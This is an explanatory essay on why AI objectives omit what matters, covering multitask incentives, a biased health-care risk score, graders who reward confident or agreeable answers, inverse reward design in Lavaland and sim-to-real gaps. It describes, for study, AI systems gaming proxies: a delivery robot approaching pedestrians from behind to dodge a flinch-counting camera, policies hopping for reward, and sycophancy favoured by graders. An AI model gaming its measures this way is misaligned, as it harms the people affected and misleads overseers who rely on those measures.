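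If the tests have no random error, the formula reduces to α = 2 − ½B₂. When an hour on thinking is worth 2, the best bonus is 1. When it is worth 4, the best bonus is zero, so the school should pay a flat salary even though it has a perfect test of basic skills and a teacher who responds to money. At 6 the best bonus is −1, so the school would have to pay her less for better results. She could defeat that scheme by letting the results slip, which takes no effort, and in such cases Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend no bonus.

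The effect is stronger when effort is fully interchangeable between tasks. The paper's example is a builder who remodels a home. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done without care is worthless to her. Suppose the builder will happily work 40 hours for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how he divides them. With no bonus for speed, the owner can ask him to spend 30 hours on care and 10 on speed, and he has no reason to refuse. With any bonus for speed, however small, an hour spent on speed pays more than an hour spent on care, so he spends all his time on speed. Penalising speed doesn't work either, because he would then make no effort to finish on time and would work fewer hours. The best contract is therefore a fixed fee.

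The result reverses if the tasks help each other. If pupils who read fluently are easier to teach to think, C₁₂ is negative, and the school should offer a larger bonus for basic skills than it would if they were the only task. Opponents of test-based pay are assuming that the tasks compete for teachers' effort, which has to be checked school by school.

Real pay schemes fit the model fairly well. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to American fast-food chains, where franchisees keep at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales while managers of near-identical company-owned stores typically get no explicit incentive. A franchisee owns the store's long-term value and will look after it even with a strong incentive to raise sales, whereas a manager on commission might neglect it. The model can explain this pattern, but the pattern does not test the model, and other explanations are possible. Holmstrom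 and Milgrom concede, for example, that home-building contracts may lack deadline bonuses because owners keep changing the design.

### What carries over to an AI system

The model's competition between tasks also applies to AI systems, even though they don't tire, enjoy their work or dislike risk. A teacher's tasks compete because the teacher has limited energy, while a machine's compete because of limits in the world. The parcel robot can follow only one path at a time, and slowing down for a pedestrian takes seconds that its objective counts. The shared budget in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* creates the same kind of competition.

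If effort is no burden to a system, nothing inside it slows its shift towards the measured task. The teacher stops at 8 hours of basic skills because a ninth would exhaust her. The robot keeps giving up courtesy to save seconds until doing so saves no more time, which makes it more like the builder than the teacher.

The advice to use weak incentives doesn't carry over directly either. Halving a teacher's bonus changes what she does because her own preferences then count for relatively more. But halving every weight in the robot's objective doesn't change which behaviour scores highest, so the designer has to weaken the optimisation itself, for example by stopping it early.

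Language models are an intermediate case. They have already learned habits from human writing when reward training starts, and developers often add a penalty for moving far from those habits. The penalty limits how much the model changes in response to the reward, as effort does for the teacher, so a smaller reward leaves more of the old behaviour in place. Whether that protects an unmeasured quality depends on how good the old habits were.

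Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting the work, so that one person does the measurable tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest for a salary. An AI developer could likewise automate only the measurable part of a job. This works when the tasks can be separated, but the robot's can't, because it has to be considerate while it drives.

### Health costs in place of health

Hospitals and insurers in the United States run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give chronically ill people specially trained nurses and extra appointments. Places are scarce, so software ranks patients by a risk score. The programmes are meant for the patients with the greatest medical need, but according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, the designers used health care spending as a proxy for need, as was common in the industry. Insurers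 have a bill for every treatment but no comparable record of how much care each patient needs.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product of this type, which affected millions of patients. Among patients to whom the algorithm gave the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, as shown by signs of uncontrolled illness. Removing the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

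The cause was the choice to predict spending on treatment, which leaves out untreated illness. Suppose two people have the same three chronic diseases. One sees specialists regularly and has bills of $9,000 a year, while the other can't easily get to a clinic and has bills of $5,000. Software that forecasts both bills perfectly will still rank the first person as needier. Black patients in the United States more often had the smaller bill because they had worse access to care.

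Checking the cost forecasts more carefully wouldn't have revealed this, because they were equally good for both groups (*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, 2025). After the study appeared, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, which sold the product, telling it to either show that the algorithm didn't discriminate or stop using it. According to Government Technology, the company replied that the researchers had confirmed how well the model predicted cost, as its makers had intended. That was true, but it didn't address whether the algorithm discriminated.

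Obermeyer and his co-authors took their findings to the manufacturer. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the company found the same bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. Changing what the software predicted removed most of the bias. The reduction was 86% by one measure, though the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* quotes the paper as giving 84%.

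Health need could have been measured, at least roughly, by counting chronic conditions. The data for that count existed, but cost was the more convenient number. When designers call a variable hard to measure, they may mean only that measuring it takes more work than using a number they already have.

Researchers have continued to study the case. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines how the choice of information that goes into a risk score affects who gets help when the score's target is a flawed proxy. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* offers a way to spot a bad target early. Its method labelled 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data, by total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions, then compared how the three targets behaved for Black and White patients. With so small a sample, the check is practical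 to run before a product goes on sale. However, it can only choose among the targets someone has thought to include, and someone must also suspect that the targets should be compared by race.

### What a grader can judge in a few minutes

Developers train language models partly by having a grader, either a person or another model, compare two answers. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the one the grader preferred. In a few minutes, a grader can see which answer is longer, which sounds more confident and which agrees with the person who asked. Checking which is correct may take an hour of research, and nobody can know at the time of grading which will have helped the person more a year later.

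A grader who can always identify the correct answer by checking can still reward wrong answers if she lacks time to check every pair. Suppose each pair contains a correct but hesitant answer and a confident but wrong one. She checks one pair in five and always picks the correct answer in those. In the rest, she goes by tone and picks the correct answer 30% of the time. Correct answers then win 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44% of comparisons, so training favours confident errors.

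Adding graders of the same kind makes the correct answer less likely to win. If three of them judge independently and vote, it wins only 41% of the time, because a majority vote favors whichever answer each grader is more likely to pick. The developer may also take their agreement as a sign of quality. More checking does help, and in this example the correct answer wins more than half the time once graders check more than two pairs in seven. This is a reason to use model graders that can check easily.

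Graders' instructions matter as well as their ability. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the frontier models detected the decline in quality when they graded without the rubric, so a developer could have recovered much of what was missing by asking the graders a broader question.

A broader question doesn't help when the grader can't see the relevant evidence, as when a judge has only a video of the care robot pressing on its patient's arm. Long-term benefit is even harder to judge. If someone asks whether to leave a job and put their savings into a café, a warm and encouraging answer may please them today, but there will be no accounts from the café for a year. Checking more pairs can't help, because the outcome isn't known at the time of grading. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it had made the model too agreeable, and people tend to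 reward agreeableness on the spot.

### Why the omission survives revision

Designers who know a variable is missing often still don't add it in the next round, because they judge each round by the same measurements as the last. Suppose the parcel robot's team knows that pedestrians matter but measures only breakages and delivery time. Every month it tries two new versions and keeps the one with the better figures. One version passes a little closer to people's ankles and saves ten seconds per trip. The team keeps it, and does the same with a similar change each month. After a year the robot is two minutes faster per trip and much more frightening to pedestrians, and the team's figures have improved every month.

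More such rounds would have made the cost-predicting software forecast bills more accurately, but the patients who couldn't get to a clinic would have stayed near the bottom of the list. Researchers discovered the bias when they compared the scores with records of the patients' illnesses rather than their bills.

People adapt to the measurements too. The journalist David Halberstam described a visit by McNamara to Danang in 1965, where a Marine colonel was explaining the local situation. McNamara interrupted to restate it in numbers. The colonel gave the rest of his briefing in percentages, and McNamara later praised him as one of the finest officers he had met. Desmond FitzGerald of the CIA told McNamara that most of the statistics were meaningless, and McNamara never asked him for another briefing. Halberstam was a harsh critic of McNamara, so the anecdotes may be unfair, but they illustrate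 how an organisation can lose the people who would have reported an omission.

### Is a crude measure better than none?

A designer can keep a hard-to-measure variable in the formula by measuring it roughly, and the teacher model supports this remedy when the errors are random. Take the case where an hour on thinking is worth 4 and the best bonus for basic skills was zero, and suppose the school starts marking essays as a rough test of thinking. If the marks are noisy enough that rσ² = 3, the general version of the formula gives a bonus of 1 for thinking and 0.5 for basic skills. Because thinking is now rewarded too, the school can reward basic skills without drawing the teacher's time away from thinking. She still spends 4 hours on basic skills but now spends 5 on thinking, and the joint gain to her and the school, after her costs and the risk she bears, rises from 48 to 50.

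The argument from random error is even stronger for an AI system. Noise is a problem in the model because the teacher dislikes an uncertain income. A system trained on millions of trips responds to the average, so random errors mostly cancel out and only slow its learning.

Systematic errors don't cancel out, and a system can learn to exploit them. Suppose the robot's team adds a camera that counts visible flinches. The robot can lower the count by giving people more room or by approaching from behind, where the camera doesn't capture their faces. If approaching from behind is quicker, the robot will learn to do that. The team would then see fewer flinches recorded, but pedestrians would be worse off than with no camera.

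*Games People Play*, a commentary on how New Zealand hospitals gamed a target for their emergency departments, remarks that there may be as many ways to game a measure as there are providers. It quotes a warning from 1956 that performance measures have undesirable consequences "whether single, multiple, or composite", so adding measures won't necessarily prevent those consequences. A crude measure can also make the people who supply the data less willing to help. *Taking the heat or taking the temperature* studied a tool with which Britain's National Health Service tried to record four kinds of harm to patients. Its developers had compromised on the definitions. Experts who liked the idea found the definitions unclear or incomplete, and the compromises strengthened staff's suspicion that the tool was meant to blame them.

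The count of chronic conditions was also crude, yet it worked. It gives mild and severe diseases equal weight and misses anything that no doctor has diagnosed. But doctors record diagnoses for their own reasons, and the software that ranks patients has little influence over what they write down. In Vietnam, the officers who reported the body count were also the ones whose success depended on it. A crude measure is therefore much more likely to work when the system can change the reading only by improving the thing being measured. The flinch camera doesn't meet this condition, because the robot can change what the camera records by choosing where to drive.

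The team could also keep the camera but leave the flinch count out of the reward. If only the engineers see the count, the robot gains nothing by approaching people from behind, and the engineers can still notice when the count rises. But if they use the count every month to decide which version to keep, they will gradually select for robots that make people flinch without the camera recording it.

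## Why can a designer not see what the training environment lacks?

The parcel robot's team can't find out in an empty test yard whether the robot frightens people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model how much a designer's tests reveal about her true objective, and this difficulty can be derived from their model in a few lines of algebra.

### A reward written for grass and dirt

In their story, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that has to reach a target quickly. She expects it to cross lawns and dirt paths, so she rewards it for reaching the target and keeping off the grass where possible, and it works well in her tests. After deployment, the robot comes to a stretch of lava. Its reward doesn't penalise lava, so it takes the shortest route, which goes straight through the lava.

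The paper treats the reward Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, gathered in one particular environment. It assumes that she is more likely to write a proxy if the robot behaves well under it in training, judged by her true objective. In symbols,

P(w̃ | w, training) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

Here w̃ is again the proxy's weights, and w is a guess at Alice's true weights. φ̃ lists the average feature values when the robot follows w̃ in the training environment. The number β represents how good a designer she is. At zero she writes proxies at random, and at high values she nearly always writes the best one. Dividing the expression by its sum over every proxy she could have written gives a probability. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, then lets us infer from the proxy she wrote which weights she probably has in mind.

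Suppose Alice could write only two proxies, which lead to these trips in training:

| Proxy | Minutes | Squares of grass | Squares of lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalises grass | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores grass | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Suppose she loses half a point for each minute, and β is 1. If she doesn't mind grass, the trip that avoids it is worth −3 to her and the trip that crosses it is worth −2, so she writes the grass-penalising proxy with probability e⁻³ ÷ (e⁻³ + e⁻²), or 27%. If she also loses a point for each square of grass, the trips are worth −3 and −5, and the probability rises to 88%. An observer who gave even odds on whether she minds grass should be 77% sure that she does after seeing her write that proxy.

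The same calculation for lava goes nowhere. Whatever lava costs Alice, the formula multiplies that cost by a zero in both rows. The trips are worth the same to her at no points per square as at a thousand, so even odds stay even. Repeating the test a thousand times multiplies together a thousand probabilities, and the weight on lava appears in none of them. (The observer might reason that someone so careful about lawns is probably careful about lava too, but that comes from what he knows about people, and the tests add nothing to it.)

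Alice's choice of proxy is uninformative about lava only if the lava count is zero in every row, meaning for every proxy she could have written. If the training map had a patch of lava in one corner, some of those proxies would have sent the robot across it. Her choice of one that avoided the patch would then be informative, even though the robot never touched lava. The training environment therefore only has to make an accident possible for her choice to carry information about it.

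The tests tell Alice no more about lava than they tell the observer, so they can't prompt her to add a penalty.

### Variables that are present but never change

It is impossible to learn from training how much a variable matters if it has the same value whatever the robot does. Suppose the parcel robot's motor makes 60 decibels of noise however it drives. If w is the weight on noise, the numerator of each trip's probability and every term in the denominator contain the factor exp(60βw), which cancels. The same is true of lava, whose value is zero on every possible training trip. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that adding the same amount to a feature on every possible trip in training leaves the inferred probabilities unchanged.

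The designer can hear the noise, unlike the lava, and may well add a term for it to the objective. But the robot drives the same way whether she sets the weight at 1 or at 100, so her tests can't help her choose. If next year's motor gets louder with speed, the weight she guessed will start to determine how fast the robot passes people's bedrooms at night.

Road grip can be constant in the same way. In an early abstract of the paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a car whose reward suits the clean roads its designer had in mind but makes it drive too fast on snowy ones.

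### Two features that always move together

In the paper's second test case, the robot has two sensors, and each reports whether a square is grass, dirt or target. Both are always right in training, so their readings vary from square to square but always agree. If Alice puts a weight of a on one sensor's target reading and b on the other's, the robot's reward for reaching the target is a + b. Weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or ½ and ½ all produce the same behaviour, so the tests can't distinguish them.

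After deployment the robot meets lava, which one sensor classifies as target and the other as grass. If target squares are worth 1 and grass squares −0.2, a lava square is worth 1 if Alice happened to base the reward on the first sensor, −0.2 if she used the second, and 0.4 if she averaged the two. In the first case the robot heads for the lava as if it were the target.

On the parcel robot's test route, the smoothest pavements might also be the widest. A reward for a smooth ride would then keep the robot where pedestrians have room, and the team might think it had learned to give them space. In an old town where the only smooth surface is a narrow, crowded arcade, the same reward would send the robot through it.

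Optimisation can also separate two features inside the training environment. In the simulated humanoid tasks in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, walking as people do earns a high benchmark reward, but so do some stranger behaviours. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote scripts that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place, and these scored about as well. A designer in this position is much better off than Alice, because anyone who watches the video can see the hopping and change the reward.

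Learning the reward from data doesn't remove the problem, because the examples can have the same gaps as a training environment. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of confusion in rewards learned from people's preferences, on benchmark tasks where the learned rewards had minimal test error. Low test error is weak evidence that a reward is right if the test and training examples come from the same source, since features that are correlated in one set will usually be correlated in the other.

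### The Lavaland experiments

If the tests don't determine the weight on lava, a robot could at least account for the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose a method called inverse reward design, which gives the robot a range of weights that fit the reward Alice wrote and the environments where she tested it. The robot then avoids routes that score badly under some of those weights.

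Inverse Reward Design tested this in a simulated grid called Lavaland, comparing a robot that used inverse reward design with one that took the proxy reward literally. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The measure was how often each robot's route crossed at least one square of lava.

Two of the four conditions gave the robot convenient features. One had a ready-made lava indicator that was never switched on in training, and the other had the two sensors that give conflicting readings for lava. The researchers drew the proxies for these conditions at random, and inverse reward design reduced the number of routes through lava in both. The paper plots the rates as bars without printing the values, so the size of the improvement is hard to quote.

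The other two conditions are closer to a real omission, because nobody had built a lava feature. The robot observed 50 raw numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The intended rewards were 1 for target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the researchers took 1,000 samples of the three familiar terrains and fitted a linear formula to predict the reward from the 50 numbers. The robot using inverse reward design mostly matched its earlier results and avoided lava, even though its designer had forgotten that lava existed.

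A robot can avoid lava without having a feature for it. Readings from lava differ from readings of grass, dirt and target in ways that those familiar readings don't differ from one another. Training barely constrains the weights on those differences, so weights that agree about every familiar square disagree widely about lava. The method detects this disagreement and so recognizes that Alice's tests don't determine lava's value, but it doesn't learn what lava is or that it is bad.

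Every method did much worse in the last condition, where a classifier labelled each square as grass, dirt or target before any scoring. The classifier had no label for lava, so it gave each lava square one of those three labels, with a fair chance of labelling at least one as a target. This discarded much of the information that made lava look unusual. A designer who reduces raw sensor data to a few meaningful categories may therefore make omissions harder to detect while making her reward easier to read.

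### What caution costs

Having a range of possible weights isn't enough to protect the robot. If it maximises its average reward over the range, it behaves as if the average weight were certain. Suppose the weights that fit the evidence put a lava square at −10, 0 or 10. The average is 0, and the robot drives through. The paper therefore makes the robot plan for the worst case, choosing the route ξ that gives the largest value of

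min over sampled w of w·φ(ξ)

It now treats the lava square as costing 10 points and takes any detour that costs less.

The robot would also take that detour around a pot of gold. Like lava, gold was absent from training, so the same range of weights applies to it, and the worst case is again −10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and expect the robot will need to ask the designer questions.

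Worst-case planning works in Lavaland partly because 95% of each test map is familiar ground, so there is usually a way round. City streets offer fewer ways round. If one metre of pavement in a hundred contains something new to the parcel robot, and these surprises are scattered independently, only 13% of 200-metre routes have none. A robot that refuses to pass any of them would deliver very few parcels. The company would have to make it less cautious, but tests that gave no information about lava can't show how much less cautious it should be.

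Planning for the worst case also requires a reference point for rewards, because otherwise shifting the zero of a feature's scale can change the plan. Measuring rewards against the robot's starting position tends to keep the robot there when the evidence is thin. Of the reference points the researchers compared, the average training trip worked best, which they suspect was because the training and test maps were so similar. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. They also chose the planning settings by comparing results on Lavaland itself, although the method is meant for environments the designer hasn't seen.

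Another weakness is that the true weights have to be somewhere in the range. The paper's example is a robot that sees terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. Probably no weighting of three colours matches what Alice wants, so the candidate rewards could all agree about a square and all be wrong. The robot would then not act cautiously.

Inverse reward design also assumes that the designer accurately understood the environment where she tested her reward. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a supervisor who wants a machine to press the switch that leads to safety but is mistaken about which switch that is. No reward can both look right to her and make the machine press the correct switch. So there is no single true reward for the machine to recover, although what she expects (to end up somewhere safe) is clear enough.

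In grid-world tests, a simplified version of inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 of the user's expectations on average, depending on the problem. The proposed method violated none, but had to ask the user between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average. The comparison is somewhat unfair to inverse reward design, because the simplified version doesn't calculate probabilities. The proposed method also has to be told in advance what the user mistakenly believes, which may be the hardest thing to find out.

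### How experts fit a reward to one setting

Alice is fictional, but researchers have watched real designers at work. Knox and colleagues found that every self-driving team that described its process used trial and error, and they knew of no research on the consequences. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied those consequences in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They first surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

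The test task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function for this task is just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did. They then changed one setting of the learning algorithm, such as the discount factor (how much future rewards count), and ranked the functions again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agents trained on one reward function averaged between 5,000 and 20,000 points at a discount factor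 of 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 at 0.8. When the researchers switched between four learning algorithms, using 107 functions written by experts, the correlations were between −0.08 and 0.25.

These scores add up performance over all of training, so they partly reflect how fast an agent learns, and the finished agents may differ less than the rankings suggest. Even so, a designer who tunes her reward with one algorithm at one setting learns little about how the reward will do with another. The algorithm is also part of the training environment, and she usually keeps it constant while she adjusts the reward's weights. Readers of her paper may not be able to check what she tuned the reward for. Of ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, only one fully described its reward, discount factor, stopping conditions and time step.

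Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people an hour each to design a reward for Hungry Thirsty. All of them had studied or used reinforcement learning, and most were graduate students. Each person tried an average of 4.1 reward functions. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the final functions encoded the task correctly. When food and water were in opposite corners, only 47% did, even though the grid was tiny.

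One participant's reward gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and 1 for being neither. An agent can collect about 0.5 a step by staying at the water and drinking forever. Leaving earns more reward only if the agent is likely to reach the food before it gets thirsty again. On the smaller of the two grids, food was 3 steps from the water in the easiest layout and 9 in the hardest. An agent can take 3 steps without becoming thirsty 73% of the time, but 9 steps only 39% of the time. So the reward produces the right behaviour when food is close, but when food is far away, the agent maximises its reward by staying at the water and going hungry.

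The software moved the food and water every time a participant trained a new agent. If all placements were equally likely, food and water would be in opposite corners a third of the time. A participant who trained only the required minimum of three agents would have about a 30% chance of never seeing that layout, and if she tested a revised reward only once, there would be a two-in-three chance that the test didn't include it.

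Exposure doesn't explain everything. Most of the experts (83%) set reward values by judging how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this approach the main cause of the faulty rewards. Someone who had thought about accumulation could have spotted the endless drinking without running another test.

The study also found that 15 of 22 participants (68%) had fitted their reward to an algorithm or its settings. Each had tried and abandoned a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One dropped a reward that averaged 138,092 with one algorithm for one that averaged 1,031. But the researchers scored every reward with their own standard settings instead of the participant's, so a final choice may have been sensible for the agent its designer was training.

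The study covered only one small task, and participants had just an hour. Still, they could have used the true score as their reward, since every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% of them added something else. Real tasks rarely have a true score that can be used this way.

### Objectives that hold only in the simulator

Robots often train in simulators, where falls do no damage and data is easy to collect. But according to the survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), behaviour learned there can be very hard to transfer to the real world. Much of the difficulty is physical, because simulated objects slip, bend and bounce differently from real ones, so even a robot with a flawless objective would still make mistakes.

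*Physical AI* (2026) separates this dynamics gap from an objective gap, which arises when success in the simulator isn't success in reality. In its example, a robot inserts a part into a fixture, and the simulator counts the job as done once the part reaches the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture. If nothing in the simulation tests whether the part holds, even a million simulated insertions won't show whether holding matters. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) describes a similar "reward gap", which may arise because the designer modelled the task incompletely or because other mismatches, such as a delayed action, change the reward the agent receives.

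More optimisation in the simulator can make a robot perform worse in reality. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) constructs an example with five states, in which the shortest path to the goal runs through a state that is harmless in simulation but impossible to recover from in reality. A robot trained perfectly in simulation takes that path and gets stuck, though a badly trained one might avoid it by luck. The example proves that this can happen but does not establish how often it does.

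It is easier to measure how often an agent fails in the real world than to find out why. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), an agent trained in simulation scored below 0.03 on two set-ups with real-world elements, on a measure that relates an agent's performance to a human's. That is close to total failure, but it doesn't show that the objective left anything out, because the agent may have been unable to cope with real inputs.

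There is also evidence that objectives designed in simulation can remain accurate on real robots. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) applied automatically generated reward functions to recordings of people remotely controlling a real robot through three tasks, such as picking up a cube. The functions separated successes from failures with an average accuracy score of about 96.5%, where 50% is chance. This is encouraging for short tasks with a clear outcome, but human operators produced all the failures in the test. Training a robot on the reward favours whatever movements score highest, including ones no operator would try, and the researchers deliberately didn't run trained behaviour on the hardware.

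Correcting the physics doesn't automatically correct the objective. *Simulation Distillation* (2026) updates a robot's model of how the world moves with real data, but freezes the reward and value models learned in simulation (a value model estimates future reward). The method improved faster and more reliably than earlier methods on two manipulation tasks and two walking tasks. However, the paper warns that the frozen models can stop distinguishing the best real-world behaviour from the rest, after which performance stops improving.

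### Does more varied training solve the problem?

One might reply that Alice should have tested on more kinds of ground. Many robotics teams do something similar by randomising the simulator's friction, weights, lighting and layouts, so that the real world looks like one more variation.

This works well for the conditions a team chooses to vary. If the parcel robot's simulator includes ice on some trips, the weight on ice no longer cancels, and a reward that ignores ice leads to visible skidding. Varying features independently also separates those that used to occur together, such as pavement smoothness and width. Even a fault that needs ten particular conditions at once appears about once in a thousand trips if each condition is independently present on half of them, and a simulator can run that many trips with little compute.

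A designer who randomizes the simulator still has to list what to vary, and that list can have the same gaps as the objective. An engineer who never thought of ice when she wrote the reward is unlikely to add an ice setting to the simulator. Running a thousand times more trips with random friction, lighting and parcel weights does not add burglars to the simulator either. Some methods, such as the one in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), choose revealing test environments for the designer, but they too need a set of environments to choose from.

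The simulator also has to include the consequences of what it varies. The team could randomise the number of simulated pedestrians, their speed and their clothes. But if each pedestrian is a moving cylinder that the robot must not touch, none of them can be frightened, and the simulator records no failure when the robot passes two centimetres from their ankles. *Physical AI* similarly recommends randomisation for the dynamics gap and broader scenes and tasks for unfamiliar situations. For the objective gap, it instead recommends comparing the simulator's definition of success with physical outcomes, then redefining success and relabelling the data.

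Trials on real streets are a better answer, because streets vary in ways nobody had to list, such as pedestrians flinching. But the team still chooses the town and the month, so a trial in July has no ice. Some variables also don't start to vary until the system is in wide use. Burglars have no reason to follow ten trial robots that come and go unpredictably, but they might follow a thousand that deliver to the same streets every afternoon.

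## Why do people fail to list what matters, and what can no one foresee?

An objective, a simulator's settings and a plan for street trials all start as a list that someone writes. The parcel robot's designer left dropped kerbs off her list because she forgot them, a recall failure that a reminder would have fixed. The burglars were an unforeseen contingency, so nobody could have reminded her of them. Psychologists have measured recall failure quite well, but unforeseen contingencies are harder to study because an experimenter can't put one on a questionnaire.

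### How much people leave off their own lists

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to write down everything that mattered to them in an important personal decision. Each student then went through a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked the ones that mattered to her, and matched these with what she had written. A ticked item without a match was something she cared about but hadn't listed.

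| Decision | People | Objectives ticked | Missing from their own list | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school (full-time students) | 62 | 13.6 | 7.6 | 56% |
| Business school (weekend students) | 70 | 14.3 | 7.7 | 54% |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 7.9 | 53% |

The internship group missed more than half of what mattered to them, even though they were choosing internships at the time and had a week to think, and the researchers sent them a reminder and encouraged them to consult other people.

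The internship group rated the objectives they had forgotten nearly as important as the ones they had listed themselves, with averages of 6.8 and 7.4 on a scale from 1 to 9. The weekend students ranked their top ten objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of unaided. Of these students, 35% had failed to list the objective they now ranked first, and 79% had missed at least one of their top five.

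Seeing an objective on the master list may have led people to say it mattered to them. To check that people weren't approving everything in front of them, Bond and colleagues added an objective that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees, to the internship ratings. It scored only 2.9, which is reassuring about the ratings but less so about the ticks, because nobody had the chance to tick it. The master list also splits some objectives finely, with separate entries for an internship that could lead to a full-time offer and one that the student would like to do full-time, which gives people more to miss. On the other hand, students were generous in matching their own objectives to the list. One counted "provides an enjoyable environment" as a match for making good networking contacts. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but it is hard to dismiss the finding that a third of people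 omitted their own top priority.

Keeney had seen something similar at Seagate, a maker of disc drives that was merging about a dozen acquired firms into a software company. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with categories such as customers and society, and sent each one a written list to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, and the executives agreed that it represented what the company wanted. On average, each had named 14 of them, or 36%. Half had named no objective for customers, and 11 had named none for society.

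The students only had to list their own wishes, while the designer of a pavement robot also has to think of what pedestrians, residents and wheelchair users want. That is unlikely to be easier, and the Seagate result suggests that the interests left out are those of people outside the organisation.

Pooling lists clearly helps, and the Seagate figures allow a rough estimate of how much was still missing after 12 interviews. Three of the 39 objectives were mentioned by only one executive each. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical rule, takes the share of mentions that occurred only once as the chance that the next mention will be new. That share was 3 out of 170, or 1.8%, so a thirteenth executive who named 14 objectives would have added about a quarter of a new objective on average. The list therefore included nearly everything Seagate executives could think of. But the estimate leaves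 out any objective that no Seagate executive would ever mention, and so does the 36%, which was measured against the 12 executives' combined list.

### What helps people remember

In a follow-up paper, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) first asked students why they had missed so many objectives when choosing a poster for their room. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, 49% said they had focused too narrowly on some aspects of the choice, and 36% said they hadn't thought hard enough.

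The researchers also looked for narrow thinking in their earlier data. They sorted the business-school objectives into four categories and ranked each student's categories by how many objectives the student had listed in them. Students listed an average of 2.60 objectives in their best category and 0.58 in their worst, whereas the researchers' model of random recall predicted 1.84 and 1.36. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because ranking the categories creates a gap even when recall is random. If a student cares about three or four objectives in each category and has a 44% chance of recalling each one, her best category will contain about 2.5 on average and her worst about 0.6, which is almost the same as the observed result.

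In the largest experiment, 295 business students listed an average of 6.4 objectives each for an internship, then received one of six requests to extend the list. All but the plainest request included a warning that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives at first, and that the ones they miss are just as important.

| Request | Objectives added | People who added any |
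|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any more under four headings | 3.56 | 81% |

Asking students to check their work did almost nothing, which suggests that a designer who only rereads her formula will find few of the variables she left out. Telling students that their list was almost certainly incomplete raised the number of additions fivefold. Students rated the additions about as important as their original objectives (7.23 against 7.28), so the higher targets didn't just lead them to pad their lists.

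Some of the additions may have been repeats, though. In a smaller experiment, 20 doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic added an average of 4.5 objectives when given a second chance with category headings, but these additions covered only 2.9 entries on the master list that the first attempt had missed. Even the students with a target of nine ended with about 11 objectives, while the earlier internship group had recognised nearly 15 as relevant.

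Seeing examples didn't help students list more objectives. Another group saw four sample objectives for choosing a business school, including the school's reputation and its ranking, before writing their own. After an adjustment for the samples, they did not list statistically significantly more objectives than unaided students, and they later ticked more that they had missed (10.8 against 7.9). The samples may have kept their attention on reputation. The parcel robot's designer therefore has a reason to write her own list before she looks at another team's reward function.

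### Causes that disappear from a diagram

People also tend to treat a list as more complete than it is. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this with diagrams that engineers use to analyse how a complex system can fail. A fault tree starts from a failure, in their study a car that won't start, and branches into its possible causes.

*Facts vs. Fears*, by the same researchers (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), describes the experiment. One group of college students saw a tree with six main branches, such as the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, plus a seventh for "all other problems". Other groups saw trees with three of the six missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch, and the instructions included a warning that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

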